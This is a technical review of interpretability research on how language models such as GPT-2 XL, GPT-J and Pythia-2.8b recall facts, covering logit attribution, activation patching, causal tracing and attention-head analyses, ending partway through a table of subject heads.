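# Parallel and additive mechanisms for factual recall in language models

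## Prompts that ask for a fact, and how each component's contribution is measured

Factual recall is when a language model completes a prompt with a fact it learned in training, without using a search engine or document. The fact is stored in the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, but they contain no entry that one could look up under "Colosseum". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study which computations a trained network performs, use factual recall as a test case, partly because the prompts are short and the right answer is known. They have repeatedly found that several parts of the network contribute toward the answer in parallel, and that the model adds their outputs together.

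Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, in *Summing Up The Facts* (2023), use prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The subject is the Colosseum, the relation is "is in the country of", and the answer, called the attribute, is Italy. The prompt starts with "Fact:" because this slightly improves performance. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the final token, "of", it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

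In Pythia-2.8b, the open model on which Chughtai and colleagues did most of their work, Italy has the highest logit for this prompt, followed by Albania, a country without a Colosseum, and Rome, the city where the Colosseum stands. This ranking suggests that the model separately raises the logits of countries and of things connected with the Colosseum. It would be odd for Albania and Rome to rank so high if the model only retrieved a single stored fact. The ranking doesn't show which parts of the network produce either effect, and finding them requires splitting the logits into each component's contribution.

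### The residual stream as a sum

Pythia, like nearly every current language model, is a transformer. It keeps one vector for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, which is a learned vector for that token, and then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer contains attention heads and an MLP, a small feed-forward network. Each head and MLP reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. That result stays in the vector unless a later component adds its negative.

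Attention heads move information between positions. To produce its output at "of", a head first turns the vector $x_j$ at every position $j$ up to that point into a value vector $W_V x_j$. It then takes a weighted average of these value vectors, with weights that depend on how well the key at each position matches the query at "of", and multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$. Because the output is a sum over source positions, it can be split to measure how much came from the subject tokens and how much from the relation tokens. An MLP works at a single position, so information about the Colosseum can reach "of" only through attention. The model reads from left to right, so the vector at "Colosseum" cannot depend on the word "country", which comes later.

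McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step from one layer to the next, at token position $t$, as

$$z_t^{l} = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l} + m_t^{l}$$

where $z_t^{l}$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $a_t^{l}$ is the output of that layer's attention heads and $m_t^{l}$ is the output of its MLP. Substituting each layer into the next gives the vector after the last layer, $L$, as the embedding plus everything that any component added:

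$$z_t^{L} = z_t^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a_t^{l} + m_t^{l}\right)$$

The attention term is itself a sum over heads. Standard descriptions of the transformer stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding the products.

The final vector becomes logits in two steps, a normalisation and a multiplication by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary:

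$$\pi_t = \frac{z_t^{L}}{\sigma}\,G\,W_U, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_{i} z_i^2}$$

Here $G$ is a learned rescaling, $d$ is the number of entries in $z_t^{L}$, and $z_i$ are those entries. (This is RMSNorm. The older LayerNorm also subtracts a mean and adds a constant, but both steps are linear and cause no difficulty.) Only the division by $\sigma$ prevents us from splitting the logits by component, because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, so a larger output from one head slightly shrinks the contributions of the other components. The usual fix is to record $\sigma$ from the actual run and treat it as a constant. The logits are then a sum with one term for each component, and a head with output $a$ has the term $a\,G\,W_U/\sigma$.

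Direct logit attribution computes that term and reads off its entry for the token of interest, here Italy. A raw entry means little, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers commonly subtract the average over the vocabulary or take the difference between two candidates, say Italy minus Albania. The difference is a sharper measure, but it misses any component that raises the logits of all countries by similar amounts. Chughtai and colleagues object to earlier work for this reason, and they needed to look at many candidate answers at once to find their four kinds of component in Pythia-2.8b.

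Direct logit attribution, which freezes $\sigma$, is probably better at finding which components favour Italy than at measuring by how much. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared each head's attribution in GPT-2 Small with the change in the correct token's logit after subtracting the head's output from the final vector and recomputing the normalisation. Over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, the two differed on average by 49% of the size of the true effect. In a version of the model fine-tuned to work without normalisation, the difference was zero. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) reports that, for the important neurons of one MLP, projecting onto the logits gave the same pattern as a proper intervention and differed only in magnitude.

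The plain sum also depends on the architecture, and some newer models don't use it. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) examines hyper-connections, which replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones and mix them through learned matrices. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes such a design with four streams, in which the mixing depends on the token. Measuring a head's contribution to Italy in such a model requires tracing its output through all the later mixing. Most of the evidence on factual recall comes from GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia, Chinchilla, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, which have a single stream.

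### Replacing an output and watching the answer

Direct logit attribution describes a run of the model without changing it. To learn what a component causes, researchers change its output and let the rest of the model run.

In activation patching, the new value comes from another run of the same model. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), one runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one component, such as an MLP. One then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replaces that component's output with the saved one, and measures how far the logits move from Rome toward Paris. Which components the experiment can detect depends on how the two prompts differ. Changing the landmark would locate components that deal with the landmark, and translating the prompt into Italian would locate those that deal with the language.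 Changing only "city of" to "country of" would locate those that determine which attribute the model outputs. The experiment can't detect components that do the same thing on both prompts, however important they are.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output, since the network still needs a value there. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation inserts the component's average output over a set of prompts. Resample ablation inserts its output on another prompt, usually repeating this for many prompts and averaging the results. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternatives for each case because single replacements gave noisy results. They consider resampling the most principled choice because it inserts values that the network produces in normal use. By contrast, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value to the model.

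The choice of replacement value affects how important a component appears. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes inserting the constant that least damages the model's performance, and compares that minimum damage with the damage under the usual methods. On standard language tasks, the usual methods typically did far more damage than the minimum, so much of a component's apparent importance came from the harm done by the inserted value rather than the loss of the component's information. With factual prompts, a replacement taken from a similar prompt can also fail to remove a component's contribution. Suppose a head promotes countries in general whenever the prompt contains "country of". If the replacement comes from "The Louvre is in the country of", the head writes nearly the same thing as before, so the experimenter has kept the contribution they meant to remove.

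### Direct effect and total effect

Ablating a component changes the input to later components, which may change their outputs in turn. McGrath and colleagues use two quantities from causal inference to separate these later changes from the loss of the component's own contribution. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the logit when the outputs of downstream components can change. The direct effect is the change in the logit when all other components keep their outputs from the intact run. With zero ablation and a constant $\sigma$, the direct effect is the component's direct logit attribution with the sign reversed.

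In an invented example, three components, A, B and C, all write at the final token and together supply the whole logit for Italy. In the intact run they add 3, 2 and 1. C is in a later layer and reads what A and B have written. It adds 3 instead of 1 when A's contribution is missing and, because it works by amplifying B, adds nothing when B's is missing.

| Run | A | B | C | Italy's logit | Change |
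|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | – |
| A zeroed, C kept at 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −3 (direct) |
| A zeroed, C free to react | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | −1 (total) |
| B zeroed, C kept at 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | −2 (direct) |
| B zeroed, C free to react | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 (total) |

A has a larger direct effect than B, but B's total effect is three times A's. Both orderings are correct because the two effects measure different things, and an experimenter who reports only one will mislead a reader who had the other in mind. C's response to the loss of A is a small example of self-repair, which also occurs in real models. In Chinchilla 7B, later layers partly offset the effect of removing an attention layer.

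The two measures can also differ because of token position. An MLP's output at the position of "Colosseum" has no direct effect on the logits at "of", because only attention can carry it there, but its total effect may still be very large.

### Contributing, sufficing and being necessary

Suppose Albania has a logit of 4.5 in all these runs. A contributes more to Italy than any other component, but it is not necessary for Italy to come first, since Italy still has a logit of 5 without it. A is not sufficient either, since it supplies only 3 on its own. B contributes less than A but is necessary. A and B together are sufficient, since they bring Italy to 5 without C. Papers on factual recall easily slip from one of these claims to another, usually from "this head contributes" to "the model needs this head".

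Patching can test whether an activation is sufficient or necessary for an answer, depending on the direction of the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish denoising from noising. Denoising copies an activation from the normal run into a run on an altered prompt and tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising copies an activation from the altered run into the normal run and tests whether the normal run can do without the original. If an output requires both of two components, noising finds each of them, but denoising one at a time finds neither. If either component is enough, denoising finds each of them, but noising one at a time finds neither. Sufficiency also depends on what the altered prompt leaves in place. For example, patching in the output of a head that reads from "Colosseum" during a run on "The Louvre is in the country of" may well make Italy the top prediction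 again, but the altered prompt already made country names more likely.

Single ablations mislead most when causes are redundant. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if one throw is removed, so removing one cause at a time would suggest that neither rock had any effect. Mueller adds that in neural networks, several causes of one effect are more often additive than truly redundant. Each contributes a measurable amount, so removing one reduces a continuous measure such as the logit even when the top answer stays the same.

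Logits measure a component's contribution better than probabilities do. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Rank is cruder still, because it credits whichever component happens to move the answer past a competing token. With any of these measures, a result is established only for the prompts and replacement values used in the experiment. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that if ablating a set of components changes behaviour, this shows that the ablation has an effect on those prompts, but not yet that the behaviour resides only in those components.

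### What it means for a fact to be gone

Claims that a model has lost a fact are imprecise in the same way. An ablation or an edit may lower the probability of Italy but leave it in first place. It may also push Italy down to second or third, so that a model that always picks the top token answers Albania. In that case the fact is still easy to recover. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), on methods for making a model forget, lists random sampling of outputs among the known ways to recover supposedly deleted knowledge.

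In the strict sense, a model has lost a fact only if no prompt recovers it. *Cascade* (2026) approximates this test by asking for each of 400 facts in five ways, including a paraphrase, an indirect question and a partial clue. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies the first token of the answer and lets the model produce the rest. Such tests are necessary because even an unmodified model fails to recall many facts that it holds. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one context that resembles the original source. It counts a fact as known only if the model answers correctly across different phrasings and in both directions, from subject to answer and from answer to subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts tested, but such models could not recall 25–33% of the facts when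 they had to answer without intermediate reasoning.

No finite set of prompts can therefore prove the strict claim, and *Inside-Out* (2025) reports evidence of the gap. In some cases, a model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts at a question, even though its internal scoring ranked that answer above every incorrect candidate.

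## GPT-2 XL and GPT-J: attributes gathered on the subject, then extracted

Before Chughtai and colleagues described factual recall as a sum of parallel contributions, the leading account was that it happens in two steps. The model first loads facts about the subject into the vector at the subject's last token. Then, at the prompt's final token, it extracts the one fact that the relation specifies. Most of the evidence came from two studies of GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). The figures below describe models of that generation, which date from 2021 or earlier and are tiny by current standards.

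### Corrupting the subject and restoring one state

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they process the prompt normally and save every internal vector. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens, which makes the subject hard to identify. In the third, they keep the same noise but restore the saved vector at one token position and one layer, then let the rest of the model run from there. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carried enough information about the Space Needle to restore the answer.

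Writing $o$ for the right answer, $P$ for its probability in the normal run and $P_*$ for its probability in the noised run, the two quantities of interest are

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\ \text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

The total effect (TE) is the damage done by the noise. The indirect effect (IE) is how much of that damage disappears when the vector $h_i^{(l)}$ at token $i$ and layer $l$ is restored.

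Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They drew ten noise samples per prompt, with three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings. On average, the noise cut the probability of the correct token from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring vectors in the last layers at the final token recovered much of the drop, as expected, since the model's prediction is computed there. More surprisingly, restoring vectors in the middle layers at the last token of the subject was also effective. Restoring the layer 15 vector there recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the drop.

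That vector already contains the outputs of many components, so Meng and colleagues next restored the outputs of MLPs and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the final token, where restoring ten attention layers centred on the 32nd raised the probability to 16.5%, about 8 points above the noised run. They call these two places the early site and the late site.

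A further experiment tested whether the model needs the computation done by the MLPs at the early site, or whether they only pass information along. The experimenters restored a vector at the last subject token as before, but fixed the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the noised run. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers now had no effect, because the MLPs in later layers could not process it. In higher layers, restoration worked almost as well as before. Fixing the attention outputs instead produced no such difference between lower and higher layers. So the middle MLPs add something to the vector that the model needs for the answer.

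Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP takes a representation of the subject as input and outputs memorised properties of it. These outputs accumulate in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the accumulated information to the final token. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. They tested this with ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of a single middle MLP.

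Some facts did not follow the average pattern. The prediction for the maker of Windows Media Player depended on the word "Windows", and restoring the vectors at the end of the name had little effect. The prediction for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric depended on "Mitsubishi". The prediction for where Madame de Montesson died depended mainly on "Madame", which looks more like a guess based on her title than recall of a fact about her. In another case, where the model had low confidence, no group of MLPs within the subject was decisive. GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX gave similar traces overall, though attention in the first layers at the last subject token had a more visible effect than in GPT-2 XL.

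### How much of the early peak comes from the method

The noise that Meng and colleagues used is unlike any input the model receives in training. Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, using 145 pairs of prompts to compare noise with replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. Noise again gave a clear peak around layer 16. The peak was far less distinct when they replaced the subject, and the maximum under noise was two to five times as high, depending on how many layers they restored together.

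They suspect that noise disrupts the model's mechanisms as well as removing information. Their evidence, which they present as tentative, comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 Small must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They do not conclude that the early site is an illusion. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that this method's results are highly sensitive to the amount of noise. Meng and colleagues had already found that noise of one standard deviation, instead of three, did too little damage for them to see which vectors repaired it.

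Restoring several layers at once enlarges the peak too. Zhang and Nanda restored MLPs one at a time and added up the effects over each window of layers. Restoring all the MLPs in a window together gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as these sums. One possible reason is that the layers together perform a computation that none of them can perform alone. Another is that restoring a whole window keeps corrupted information from flowing through it.

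How strongly the effects concentrate on the last subject token also depends on the measure. When Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects, the effects at that token were 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens if measured by probability, but only 1.22 times if measured by the difference between two logits. I think the early site in GPT-2 XL is real but broader than the original plots suggest, which weakens any claim that a fact is stored in one particular layer.

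### Blocking attention to the final token

Causal tracing finds where useful information is located. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) asked when that information moves to the final token. Only attention can move it, so they blocked attention at chosen layers and checked how the answer changed. They took prompts from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset and kept only those the model completed correctly, which left 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. For example, the models complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

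Their method, attention knockout, works on the scores from which a head computes its attention weights. To stop position $r$ from reading position $c$ in a given layer, they set the corresponding entry of the attention mask to minus infinity in every head:

$$M_{rc}^{\ell+1,\,j} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } j$$

The softmax turns that score into a weight of zero, and the head spreads its attention over the remaining positions. Information blocked in one layer could still pass through a neighbouring one, so they blocked it across nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

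Blocking the final token from attending to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle and upper layers. Blocking it from attending to the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final token before information about the subject. This held whether the subject came before or after the relation in the sentence, so word order alone does not explain it.

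The subject's last token mattered most. The prediction usually stayed the same when the prompt's final token could attend only to that part of the subject, but its probability typically fell by 50–100% when the final token could attend only to an earlier part.

The sizes of these effects are less certain than their order. GPT-like models depend heavily on the first token of a prompt, whatever word it is, and in many of these prompts the first token belongs to the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the rest of the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5–20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation shrank from about 20% to under 5%. The two separate peaks remained.

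### What the subject's last token contains

Geva and colleagues then examined the subject's vector as it stands by the time the final token attends to it. They multiplied the vector by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the model's final vector, and listed the tokens with the highest scores. For "Iron Man", GPT-2 XL gave "Marvel", "Ultron", "comics", "armor" and "Stark", among others.

To measure this over many subjects, they defined the attributes rate as the share of the vector's top 50 tokens that appear in a set of candidate tokens for the subject. They built each set from the words in Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject, leaving out common words, which gave a little over 1,000 candidates per subject. At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at the first subject token, the token after the subject or the final token.

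The measure is loose because it counts any word that appears near the subject's name in Wikipedia as an attribute. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Reading a middle-layer vector through the unembedding matrix is also an approximation, and Geva and colleagues acknowledge that it is least accurate in early layers. A high rate means that the vector has gained many associations with the subject, some of which are not facts about it.

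Little of this richness comes from the embeddings. Averaging the embeddings of a subject's tokens gave an attributes rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. To find the source of the rest, Geva and colleagues set the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs or attention layers to zero at the last subject token and measured the rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Removing early MLPs reduced the rate by about 88% on average, while removing attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. They call this gathering of attributes "subject enrichment".

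Some of the 88% may reflect general damage to the model, because zero is an unusual output for these layers, and Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly affects the output on any task. Still, the result agrees with causal tracing that MLPs do most of the processing at the subject, and it indicates that layers before the peak found by Meng and colleagues also contribute.

### Extraction by attention

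In the last step, the final token obtains "Apple" from a vector that encodes many things associated with Beats Music. Geva and colleagues multiplied each attention layer's output at the final token by the unembedding matrix and checked whether the top token was the model's eventual answer. They call a match an extraction event. At least one attention layer produced a match for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J. At least one MLP layer did so for 31.3% and 41% of prompts, respectively.

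They repeated the count while hiding some positions from the final token:

| What the final token could not read | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| The subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Everything except the subject | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Everything except the last subject token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |

In GPT-2 XL, the last subject token and the final token together supported more extraction than the whole subject without the final token. Geva and colleagues concluded that the critical information is concentrated in those two positions. In GPT-J, the same two positions supported less extraction than the subject alone, which fits this conclusion less well. The dependence on the first token may distort both columns.

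Attention still ranked the right answer first for more than a quarter of prompts when the final token could not attend to the subject. Words after the subject may have carried information about it to the final token. In other cases, the relation alone may have been enough for a correct guess.

Two further tests suggest that attention does more than copy an answer that already ranks first in the subject's vector. When Geva and colleagues read the subject's vector directly at extraction events, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, but it ranked first in the attention layer's output. When they gave the attention layers an earlier, less enriched version of the subject's vector, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Using earlier versions of the vectors at other positions lowered the rate less, which implies that the relation is ready for use after very few layers.

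Some of the knowledge appears to lie in the attention heads. Combining a head's value and output matrices with the embeddings gives a table of the output tokens it promotes for each input token. In 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head had the answer among its top ten outputs for one of the subject's tokens. One head in GPT-2 XL linked "iPod" to "Apple". The tables only approximate what a head does when the model runs, because they use raw embeddings and the head then receives enriched vectors. Still, these results count against the view that MLPs alone store facts.

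In this account, recall has three stages: early MLPs enrich the subject representation, information about the relation reaches the final token, and the final token's representation is used to extract the matching attribute from the subject.

### Looking for athletes' sports in individual neurons

The account of the first stage, in which early MLPs look up facts, doesn't explain how they do it. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain this for one narrow kind of fact in Pythia-2.8b: whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They chose 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Each prompt began with an example about golf, to show the model what kind of answer to give without favouring any of the three sports.

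Names make the task hard because "Michael" and "Jordan" each belong to many people, so the model must combine the tokens before it can look anything up. In Pythia-2.8b, attention in the first two layers combines the name's tokens at the last one. MLPs 2 to 6 then turn the result into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. Later attention heads, especially head 20 in layer 16, move the sport to the prompt's final token.

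The team tested this outline by replacing parts of the model with simpler ones. They built a classifier from that head's weights and the unembedding columns for the three sports. It identified the sport from the name's vector with about 90% accuracy by layer 6 and 98% at layer 16. Accuracy fell only slightly when the model saw nothing but the athlete's name, which is direct evidence that enrichment happens whatever the question. When the team also removed the later attention layers from the lookup, accuracy at layer 6 was 85%.

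This reduced the problem to five MLPs, where the team looked for the neurons responsible. Their simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons detect combinations of name tokens, with each neuron firing for a set of athletes and promoting all the facts the model stores about them. A neuron that fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also fire for "Tim Jordan", but such errors would average out if each neuron fires for a different set.

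Google DeepMind's tests contradicted this hypothesis. If each neuron worked directly from the name, the five MLPs would not need one another's outputs, yet cutting the connections between them clearly hurt performance. If the hypothesis were right, the same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person, but across nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were almost unrelated to those that mattered for another. The one moderate correlation was between the year he entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympic appearance, perhaps only because both answers are years.

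A third test measured how far a neuron responds to a full name beyond its responses to the parts. With $A$ for the first name, $B$ for the surname and $E$ for the average activation, this excess is

$$E(A \wedge B) - E(\neg A \wedge B) - E(A \wedge \neg B) + E(\neg A \wedge \neg B)$$

The excess is zero for a neuron that only adds up evidence from the two names, and positive for one that detects their combination. The team compared the excess that neurons created themselves and sent directly to head 20 with the total excess reaching that head. The median share was about 23%, so much of the combining must happen in intermediate steps.

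The second hypothesis allowed for such steps. Early layers would scramble each name into a nearly unique code, as a hash function does, and later layers would look up the code. In its pure form, this hypothesis predicts that the sport could not be read from the early layers better than by chance. But a classifier reached 50% accuracy even on the summed name tokens, where chance was 33%, and it improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The MLPs did break up the additive structure of names more than MLPs with shuffled weights did, so a partial version of the hypothesis may be true, but the team found it very hard to test.

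One neuron in layer 5 does have a recognisable role. It is generally more active for baseball players, and replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on those players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "goalkeeping", so even this neuron has no single meaning.

The team considered their attempt to explain the lookup neuron by neuron mostly a failure. Their best explanation is that arbitrary facts have little structure to find. Knowing Tim Duncan's sport barely helps predict George Brett's, so nothing in training would favor tidy intermediate concepts. The study covered only 1,500 facts and roughly 50,000 neurons, and a neat mechanism might still exist. The broader result, that the sport becomes readable at the end of the name, can be used without one.

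### Why wrong answers also score highly

In the three-stage account, a single query selects the right attribute. Chughtai and colleagues read this as an algorithm that extracts only the correct fact from those stored with the subject. Such an algorithm does not fit the high ranks of Albania and Rome after the Colosseum prompt, and other prompts in Pythia-2.8b show the same pattern. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", Belgium ranks second and Paris third. After "Stephen Hawking is a professor at the university of", Edinburgh and Manchester rank directly behind Cambridge.

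The experiments were poorly suited to detecting these competitors. Extraction events record only whether the right answer ranked first, not what else an attention layer promotes. Causal tracing normally corrupts only the subject, so it misses components that respond only to the relation. In the athlete study, every prompt asked for a sport and the classifier chose among three sports, so the experiment could not show why sports score highly.

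Attention knockout showed that the relation matters, but not how. Geva and colleagues interpreted the relation as part of a query that the final token uses to extract an attribute from the subject. Relation heads could instead raise the logits of many countries directly, while subject heads raise those of Paris and France regardless of the question. Blocking attention to the relation would lower the probability of France in either case.

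## Pythia-2.8b: four kinds of component that add to the answer

Chughtai and colleagues attribute the high ranks of wrong answers such as Albania and Rome to separate groups of components in Pythia-2.8b. Some attention heads read the subject and promote things associated with it, such as Rome. Other heads read the relation and promote many countries, and the MLPs at the final token have much the same effect. A third group of heads reads both the subject and the relation. Italy ranks first because all four kinds of component promote it.

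### The prompts and the two sets of candidates

Chughtai and colleagues wrote a small dataset of 106 prompts by hand, covering 10 relations with between 6 and 15 subjects each. The relations ask for countries and sports, as well as a country's capital, the city or continent of a landmark, an athlete's league, a professor's university, the company behind a product and the main macronutrient of a food. The researchers kept a prompt only if the right answer had one of the model's ten highest logits, and it usually had the highest.

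They wrote their own prompts because existing datasets contain cases that would confuse the analysis. "The Eiffel Tower is in" allows both Paris and France. "Football" and "soccer" can name the same sport. A model can answer a question about the city of the Sydney Opera House by copying "Sydney" from the prompt, and it can guess that Michael is male without knowing which Michael the prompt means. They also required the first token of each answer to identify that answer almost uniquely.

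These requirements left mostly common answers from well-defined categories, which limits how far the results generalize. Heads that serve several purposes generally write frequent words more strongly than rare ones, so sports and countries are easy to spot in their outputs. Chughtai and colleagues report that the same pattern holds for less common words but is less clear in individual components.

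For each prompt, they compared the right answer with two sets of candidates. With subject $s$ and relation $r$, the sets are

$$S = \{x : (s, r', x) \text{ is a fact for some relation } r'\}, \qquad R = \{x : (s', r, x) \text{ is a fact for some subject } s'\}$$

$S$ contains the attributes of the subject, and $R$ contains the possible answers to the relation. For "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", $S$ includes NBA, Lakers and USA, while $R$ includes tennis, golf and football. The right answer, here basketball, is always in both sets. The researchers had GPT-4 propose members of each set and then filtered the lists by hand. The lists are incomplete, and the list of countries, for example, was missing Burkina Faso.

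Members of both sets rank near the top of the final logits. In the examples below from Chughtai and colleagues, ranks count from 0, and the wrong answers are the highest-ranked ones on their lists.

| Prompt | Right answer | Wrong answers in $R$ | Wrong answers in $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the country of | France (0) | Belgium (1), China (13) | Paris (2), Europe (12) |
| Tom Brady plays the sport of | football (0) | golf (2), baseball (3) | quarterback (4), NFL (23) |
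| Michael Jordan plays in the league called the | NBA (0) | NFL (9), PGA (13) | United States (6), USA (23) |
| Alan Turing is a professor at the university of | Manchester (0) | Cambridge (1), Edinburgh (2) | computer science (13), Bletchley Park (29) |
| England has the capital city of | London (0) | Kuala Lumpur (35), Beijing (40) | Queen Elizabeth (219), English (236) |

The best wrong answers in $R$ usually rank above the best ones in $S$. Paris is weak evidence, because it is so closely associated with France that anything promoting one is likely to promote the other. "United States" is better evidence, because it is not a league and yet ranks above the NFL. The England prompt fits the pattern poorly, because none of its listed wrong answers ranks near the top.

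### Splitting a head's contribution by source token

Because a head's output is a sum over source positions, its direct logit attribution can be split in the same way, for example into what it read from "Colosseum" and what it read from "country". Let $t$ be the final position, $\alpha_{tk}$ the head's attention weight from $t$ to position $k$, and $\hat{x}_k$ the normalised vector that the head reads at $k$. The contribution of position $k$ to the logits through head $h$ is

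$$\pi_t^{h,k} = \frac{\alpha_{tk}\,\hat{x}_k\,W_V W_O\,G\,W_U}{\sigma}$$

where $G$, $W_U$ and the fixed $\sigma$ are the same as for ordinary direct logit attribution. Adding up $\pi_t^{h,k}$ over all positions gives back the head's ordinary attribution. Chughtai and colleagues add it up separately over the subject's tokens and over the relation's tokens, which include the final "of".

They use this split to define the types of head. For each relation, they average a head's contribution to the right answer over all the prompts with that relation:

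$$\rho = \frac{\text{average contribution from the subject's tokens}}{\text{average contribution from the relation's tokens}}$$

A head with $\rho > 10$ is a subject head for that relation, and a head with $\rho < 1/10$ is a relation head. The remaining heads that matter for the answer are mixed heads. A head can be one type for sports and another for countries. The threshold of 10 is arbitrary. Although the definition does not use attention weights, subject heads attend mostly to the subject and relation heads mostly to the relation.

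The split shows which words a head read from, but the information may have come from elsewhere in the prompt. Earlier layers may already have moved facts about the Colosseum to the word "country", and the method would then count those facts as coming from the relation. Chughtai and colleagues think the split is mostly sensible for their short prompts but could be misleading for longer ones.

Every form of direct logit attribution also counts a component's full contribution, even if later components remove most of it before the final vector. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) shows this in a four-layer transformer, where some heads consistently remove what earlier heads have written. This is a particular concern for components with many layers after them, such as two of the important relation heads in Pythia-2.8b, which are in layers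 13 and 14.

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) later applied this split to classifiers they trained to identify the relation from the outputs of attention heads. With five relations to choose from, the classifiers were right about 90% of the time in four Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the classifiers were given only the part of the outputs that came from the subject's last token. So the heads get much of the information about the relation from other tokens.

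### Subject heads

Subject heads attend from the final token to the subject and write some of its attributes. For example, L22H17 (head 17 in layer 22) writes "basketball" for Michael Jordan. It attends strongly to his name whichever attribute the prompt is about, so the model promotes "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring.

These heads cannot adapt what they write to the question, because the subject comes first in these prompts and its vector cannot depend on later words. The relation can change only the attention weight, which makes the head's output larger or smaller but can't change it from, say, a sport to a country.

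This also makes it easy to test what a subject head extracts from a subject. Chughtai and colleagues took the enriched vector at the subject's last token, passed it through the head's value and output matrices and then the unembedding matrix, and listed the top tokens that received more than 1% probability. This shows what the head would write if it gave that token all its attention. A dash means no token exceeded 1%.

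| Subject | L22H17 | L21H9 | L17H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | basketball, NBA | basketball, shooting | USA, American, Chicago |
| David Beckham | – | soccer, football | London, UK, England |
| Roger Federer | court, final, serve | tennis | Switzerland, Swiss |
| Stephen Hawking | – | – | England, Britain, London |
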